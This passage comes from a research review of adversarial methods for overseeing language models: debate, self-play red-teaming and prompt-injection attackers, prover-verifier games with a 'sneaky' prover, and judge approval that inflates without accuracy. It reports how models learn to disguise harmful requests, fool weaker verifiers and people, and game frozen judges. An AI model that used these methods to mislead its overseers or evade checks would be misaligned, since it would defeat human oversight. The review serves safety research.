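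The null result for stronger critics is uncertain because it rests on few problems and the estimates got noisier as selection became stricter. A stronger critic did help on five of ten programming problems, mainly by finding an input on which the program would fail.

One of these cases shows how easily the judge could be swayed. The task was to find how many random steps it takes, on average, to visit every point of a tree. For a centre joined to two other points, the correct answer is 5, but the program's formula gave 6. A weak critique also arrived at 6, so it found no error, and the judge put the chance that the program was correct at 59%. A stronger critique correctly rejected the formula but miscalculated the answer as 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

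A follow-up analysis found that extra critiques helped mainly when the judge's scores were averaged over all of them. Picking the harshest critique added little, except on programming problems with rebuttals. Much of the benefit may therefore come from getting several opinions, which doesn't require training a critic to win.

In Kenton and colleagues' early training runs, by contrast, a frozen critic did no better than no critic. The two results may be compatible, because best-of-n applies only weak pressure. Choosing the best of ten outputs can make a trick at most ten times as common, so one that appears in 1 answer in 10,000 can rise to at most 1 in 1,000. Training has no such limit, and in Kenton and colleagues' baseline, Alice's impersonations eventually appeared in almost every solution. A fixed critic may therefore be good enough for ten samples but fail against a solver that can learn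 the critic's habits over thousands of problems.

A critic also has to know something that the judge does not. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairs of models on programming problems and visual puzzles, again without training. Adding a critic made the judge more accurate in three pairs, mostly by stopping it from accepting wrong solutions. In these pairs the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two pairs the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less once the critic had spoken, summarising its objections instead of testing them.

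### Freezing and retraining the judge

A new version of Irving and colleagues' pixel experiment focuses on the judge, a small neural network that sees only 4 of the 36 blocks that make up an image. An agent that sees the whole image says what the image shows and chooses blocks to support the claim. In a debate, an adversary chooses half of the blocks the judge sees. The agents calculate their best moves against the judge instead of learning them.

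The researchers used a method called quantilisation to control how strongly the agents optimised. Each agent chose at random from a set top percentage of its possible moves. At 100%, every choice of blocks is random. As the percentage shrinks, the agents come closer to perfect play.

The researchers first used a frozen judge that had trained on randomly chosen blocks. As a lone agent optimized harder, the rate at which it claimed the right class fell by 3 to 23 percentage points across six sets of images. Adding an adversary prevented most of this decline. At full strength, accuracy in the debates was between 4 points below and 2 points above the accuracy with random blocks.

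The researchers then retrained the judge on the evidence that the agents chose, and most of debate's advantage disappeared. On handwritten digits, the agent named the right digit about 94% of the time both without an adversary and in two-turn debates. Four-turn debates did worse. The adversary seems to have helped mainly by keeping the agent away from the frozen judge's blind spots, and this mattered less once retraining had reduced them.

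Retraining is still not a substitute for debate, because the judge learned from the true labels, which developers lack on the questions where they most need oversight. Images are also an unusually easy case because even random blocks usually favour the right class, whereas random lines from a book rarely answer a question about it. The agents calculated their moves rather than learning them, so the experiment could not show whether two debaters that learn would cycle.

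### Which kind of progress did each run show?

The four training experiments provide evidence for different meanings of progress:

| Experiment | Latest predecessor | All predecessors | Exploitability | Outside standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arnesen and colleagues | Ratings rose with training | Beat its starting version and most opponents in the tournament | No test | Judge accuracy rose by 4 points |
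| Kenton and colleagues | Both sides improved early | No test beyond nearby checkpoints | No test | Alice's accuracy rose and stayed high |
| Wells and colleagues | No reported matches | No reported matches | No test | The solver's accuracy rose, but the judge's verdicts got worse |
| Guan and Hou | No sign of progress | No sign of progress | No test | No clear gain |

The best evidence is about performance against the outside standard, which is also what matters most to users. But it comes from mathematics problems and reading questions with known answers. For a research plan or a legal argument, developers would have little besides the debaters' results against each other. None of these experiments measured how much a fresh opponent could win against the trained debaters.

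Low exploitability would not be enough either. In the pixel debates with a frozen judge, the strongest agents played perfectly, so no opponent could have exploited them. Even so, accuracy was at most about 2 points higher than with random evidence, and far lower than that of a network that saw the whole image.

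## Attacker against defender and prover against verifier

In most of the debate experiments, the debaters learned while the judge stayed frozen. In self-play red-teaming, one model learns to elicit unsafe answers while another, or the same one, learns to avoid giving them. In prover-verifier games, the judge learns too. A prover writes solutions, a weaker verifier checks them, and developers retrain both in turn.

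### Rewards for attacking and defending

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a single language model to red-team itself by playing both attacker and defender. Their method, Self-RedTeam, starts with a request, which is harmful in half the cases. The attacker rewrites it to hide the harmful intent or to make a harmless request look suspicious, and the defender replies. A separate frozen model then judges whether the request was harmful, whether the reply was harmful and whether the defender refused.

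The defender's reward has two main parts:

- It gains if its reply is harmless and loses the same amount if the reply is harmful.
- It gains for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one, and loses for doing the reverse.

The attacker gets the opposite of both, plus a small reward for keeping the request's original intent. Without harmless requests, the defender could win every game by refusing everything.

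Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, use a simpler reward. One model again plays both sides, and a judge gives each reply a score S from 1 (a refusal or a safe redirection) to 5 (full compliance with a harmful request). The rewards are

attacker: (S − 1)/4
defender: (5 − S)/4.

A score of 2 gives the attacker 0.25 and the defender 0.75. The two rewards always add up to 1, so the game is effectively zero-sum.

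All the training requests in this second scheme are harmful, so the reward doesn't discourage models from refusing everything. On a benchmark of safe requests that look risky, the trained models refused about 25%, compared with 28% to 36% under four other defences. The comparison leaves out the undefended models, so it doesn't show whether training made the models more cautious.

Liu and colleagues proved that their defender is safe at a Nash equilibrium. The defender scores −1 for a harmful reply and at least 0 for a refusal. If some prompt drew a harmful reply, the attacker could use that prompt every time, and the defender would always score −1. The defender could do better by always refusing, so the two would not be in equilibrium.

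Liu and colleagues point out that the proof does not show that training reaches an equilibrium. "Safe" here means only that the judge rates a reply as safe. The proof also assumes that the defender always gives the same reply to a given prompt, but language models choose their words partly at random. With random replies, the proof limits only the average score. At equilibrium, a prompt could still produce a harmful reply one time in ten if the other nine replies scored well enough that the attacker had no reason to use that prompt.

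### Attacks the models had not trained on

On a benchmark of disguised harmful requests, Self-RedTeam cut the attack success rate against Qwen2.5-14B from 74% to 37%. Training the same model against a fixed set of attacks cut it only to 51%. The defender trained on fixed attacks soon looked almost perfect during training, but much of what it learned applied only to those attacks.

Attackers that adapt to their target did better. One method, which plans an attack over several turns of conversation, succeeded 76% to 88% of the time against three Qwen models before Self-RedTeam training and 62% to 80% of the time afterward. Another method, which repeatedly refines a single prompt, became 39% to 51% less successful.

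Wang and colleagues report much larger gains. They tested their models with six outside attack methods and excluded any harmful goals that had appeared in training. The attacks' average success rate against Qwen2.5-7B fell from 78% to 2%. The two studies used different attacks and judges, so the numbers don't show which method is better.

### Do old weaknesses return?

Once an attacker switches to a new method, the defender could forget how to resist the old one, just as debaters might forget how to expose lies.

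Wang and colleagues guard against this by storing failures. If the defender does badly against a prompt, that prompt goes into a pool for later training. The chance of replaying it depends on

priority = (1 − r) + c √(ln N/(n + 1)),

where r is the latest reward on that prompt, n is how often training has replayed it, N is the size of the pool and c is a constant. Hard and rarely replayed cases therefore come first. The attacker has a similar pool of goals that it failed to achieve.

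Without replay, the average attack success rate was 5% rather than 2% against Qwen2.5-7B, and 6.5% rather than 5.3% against Mistral3-8B. This fits the idea that defenders forget, but replay also gives the model extra practice on difficult prompts, which could help even if it forgot nothing. A prompt also leaves the pool once the defender handles it well, so if the defender later forgot how to handle it, the failure would go unnoticed until the attacker happened to try something similar. Wang and colleagues say that the defence's long-term stability against future attacks still needs study.

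*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence from a cross-play test. It describes an attacker that OpenAI trained with about as much computing power as it uses for the reinforcement learning of its main models. The attacker specialises in prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material a model reads, such as a web page or an email. The defender is rewarded for resisting the attack and finishing its original task, so it can't earn the reward by refusing everything.

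In a smaller controlled run, Wallace and colleagues tested attacker checkpoints against earlier and later defender checkpoints. Later attackers did better against nearly every defender. The attacker's success rate in training rose and fell as it found new approaches and the defender learned to block them, while the defender's resistance to attacks kept out of training rose fairly steadily, so the fluctuations did not mean that the two sides were merely cycling. An attacker that retains its old attacks can also return to them whenever they work, which rewards the defender for keeping its old defences.

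Attackers and defenders both need an opponent that changes. When Wallace and colleagues trained attackers against a defender that did not learn, the attackers became good at beating that defender but did worse against others. Liu and colleagues found that an attacker facing a fixed defender used one tactic in 86% of its attacks, while no tactic exceeded 30% in self-play. Early versions of GPT-Red often settled on a few kinds of attack when they faced only one defender, even though that defender was learning. Training against many defenders, as in AlphaStar's league, pushed the attacker to look for each defender's particular weaknesses.

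OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In a red-teaming exercise kept out of training, GPT-Red succeeded in fewer than 4% of its attempts against the new model. On other held-out collections, including the strongest half of GPT-Red's saved attacks, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. But GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. In the nine-round contest in Go, the defender beat all its past attackers but still lost to a new one, so a new attacker trained against the finished GPT-5.6 would be a harder test.

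### The prover-verifier game

A model trained only to get the right answer may write solutions that are hard to follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) observed this on grade-school mathematics problems. According to OpenAI, people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when assessing these solutions as when assessing less optimised ones.

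To make solutions easier to check, Kirchner and colleagues trained a large prover and a small verifier in rounds:

1. Train the verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using examples from the original prover and the provers of all earlier rounds.
2. Train the prover in two roles. In the helpful role, it tries to write correct solutions that the verifier scores highly. In the "sneaky" role, it tries to write wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.
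3. Add the new solutions to the verifier's examples, reset both models to their original weights and start again.

The prover's reward depends on how each solution scores relative to the prover's other attempts at the same problem in the same role. A solution that scores below the average of those attempts gets a reward of −1. If it scores above the average, its reward is the difference when its correctness fits the role and the negative of the difference when it doesn't. A sneaky solution 2 points above average therefore gets 2 if its answer is wrong and −2 if its answer is right.

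If the verifier commits to its strategy first and the prover can play any strategy, then at an equilibrium of the idealised game the verifier accepts the helpful prover's correct solutions and rejects every wrong solution that any prover could write. Kirchner and colleagues have no guarantee that neural networks will find such an equilibrium.

The sneaky prover needed more training each round before it could fool the verifier. Sharing one network between the two prover roles might have slowed it down, so the researchers also trained separate provers in the sneaky role alone. These also generally took longer to fool verifiers from later rounds. A verifier with about a hundredth of the prover's computing power withstood three kinds of attack for 8,000 training steps in every round after the starting one, while one with a thousandth remained exploitable until round 4.

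### Can people check the solutions?

Kirchner and colleagues gave contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution and collected nearly 16,000 judgements. The contractors became faster and more accurate over successive rounds. By the end, they could assess the helpful prover's solutions about as well as the original model's, although the helpful prover solved many more problems. Training the prover to convince the verifier had also kept its solutions checkable by people, who took no part in the training.

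The contractors also became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky prover's solutions. They saw the rounds in order in this smaller pilot study, so practice or tiredness may have affected the result. If this finding is correct, the training also teaches the model to mislead people, and developers would deploy that same network, with different instructions, as the helpful prover.

The helpful prover's solutions were easier to check, but only about 60% were correct, compared with about 80% for a prover trained only for correctness. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried to avoid this loss of accuracy by using two models. They first trained a solver for correctness and froze it. They then trained a second model, the translator, to rewrite the solver's work in a form the verifier could check, while keeping the same answer. If the solver's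 answer was wrong, a convincing rewrite reduced the translator's reward.

The solver's solutions were correct on 57.0% of test problems and the translated solutions on 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a prover trained in the ordinary game. Kim and Lee acknowledge that the ordinary prover may have scored so low partly because it had no room to reason before writing its proof. They did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

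### A judge with nobody to expose errors

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a small Qwen3 model with a judge's approval as the only goal. The model wrote answers to grade-school mathematics problems, judged them without an answer key and learned to prefer the ones it had accepted. Zhou calls this self-play, but it has no adversary because neither role is rewarded for finding mistakes.

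The share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 0.716 to 0.938, while accuracy went from 0.209 to 0.202. In a control run that rewarded exact matches to the correct answer, the gap between the judge's verdicts and the truth barely changed, and accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points. Both runs used the same learning algorithm and problems, so the inflation came from rewarding the judge's approval.

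Other models, which had played no part in the training, also accepted more of the wrong answers afterwards:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model's own judge) | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44% | 55% |

Rewarding answers only when all three model families accepted them raised the three judges' agreement on wrong answers from 41% to 73%.

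How far the verdicts can drift from the truth depends on the model's accuracy. If a is the share of correct answers, F the share of wrong answers the judge accepts and M the share of correct answers it rejects, then

acceptance rate − accuracy = (1 − a)F − aM.

The gap can never exceed 1 − a, where a is the model's accuracy. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by stopping the model from reasoning before it answered. This allowed a gap of up to about 0.8, and the observed gap was 0.74. When the model could reason, its accuracy started at 84% and the gap reached only about 0.09. The risk is therefore greatest on problems that the model usually gets wrong.

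Requiring the judge to write down its own answer before comparing closed most of the gap. It then accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 72% when it was only told to work out the answer for itself. Zhou then trained a model against a judge that solved each problem without seeing the candidate answer, and found no false acceptances among about 380 wrong answers. But this judge could solve 93% of the problems alone. In a programming test, committing to an answer first made the smallest judge less reliable because its own solutions were usually wrong. The method is therefore least useful where a weak judge has to supervise a stronger model.

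### Freezing the judge or retraining it

A frozen judge gives the other models a fixed target, so they can't cycle against it, though two debaters or an attacker and a defender can still cycle against each other. The risk is that the models learn to exploit the judge's errors, as in Zhou's experiment and in the judge hacking during debate training.

Kirchner and colleagues tested both choices in one experiment without a sneaky role. They rewarded the prover only for convincing a frozen verifier until its accuracy fell below 20%. They then retrained the verifier on correct and incorrect solutions from that run and began again. Accuracy generally took longer to collapse in later rounds, and some verifiers eventually withstood 8,000 steps. Retraining can therefore make a verifier more robust even without an explicit adversary. In a pilot study, however, people became no better at checking the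 solutions.

Retraining also makes the verifier a player, so its strategy can start to cycle. Suppose a small verifier can learn to check either arithmetic or the way a solution turns words into equations, but not both. The sneaky prover puts its errors in the arithmetic until the verifier learns to catch them there, then moves them to the equations. If the verifier trains only on the latest solutions, it loses the ability to check arithmetic, and the prover can move its errors back. Keeping old solutions in the training data stops this, but only if the verifier is large enough to learn both checks.

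Neither prover-verifier study shows such a cycle, but both mixed old solutions into the verifier's training data. Kirchner and colleagues gave every earlier round the same weight, much as fictitious play does. Kim and Lee doubled the weight with each round, so the verifier adapts faster but early errors make up a shrinking share of its training data. By round ten, only about one in 2,000 examples would come from the starting round, but Kim and Lee trained for just two rounds, too few for this to matter.

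One version of Kirchner and colleagues' game did not make steady progress. Its reward prioritised giving a correct answer, or a wrong one in the sneaky role, over convincing the verifier. The amount of training the sneaky prover needed fell between rounds 1 and 3 and rose again only from round 5. The researchers suspect the two roles had developed different writing styles, which let the verifier recognise the style instead of looking for errors. A very small classifier could tell the roles apart throughout the run. Testing every verifier on the solutions from every round would show whether the strategies also cycled.

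The verifier's size also matters. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, training became unstable and produced poor solutions. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust, possibly because the sneaky prover could predict its mistakes too easily.

Both prover-verifier studies retrained the judge on problems with known answers. Without known answers, a judge could learn only from its own verdicts or those of other models. A judge that learns from its own verdicts has the same weakness as the solvers rewarded for agreement in the Python experiments, where nothing tied the reward to the truth.

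The red-teaming studies kept their safety judges frozen. Liu and colleagues checked for judge hacking by training with one judge and testing with another, and most of the safety measures still improved. But Zhou found that wrong answers that fooled one judge often fooled the others, so agreement between judges is weaker evidence that the gains were real. Benchmarks with fixed labels are better evidence, and Self-RedTeam mostly improved on those too.
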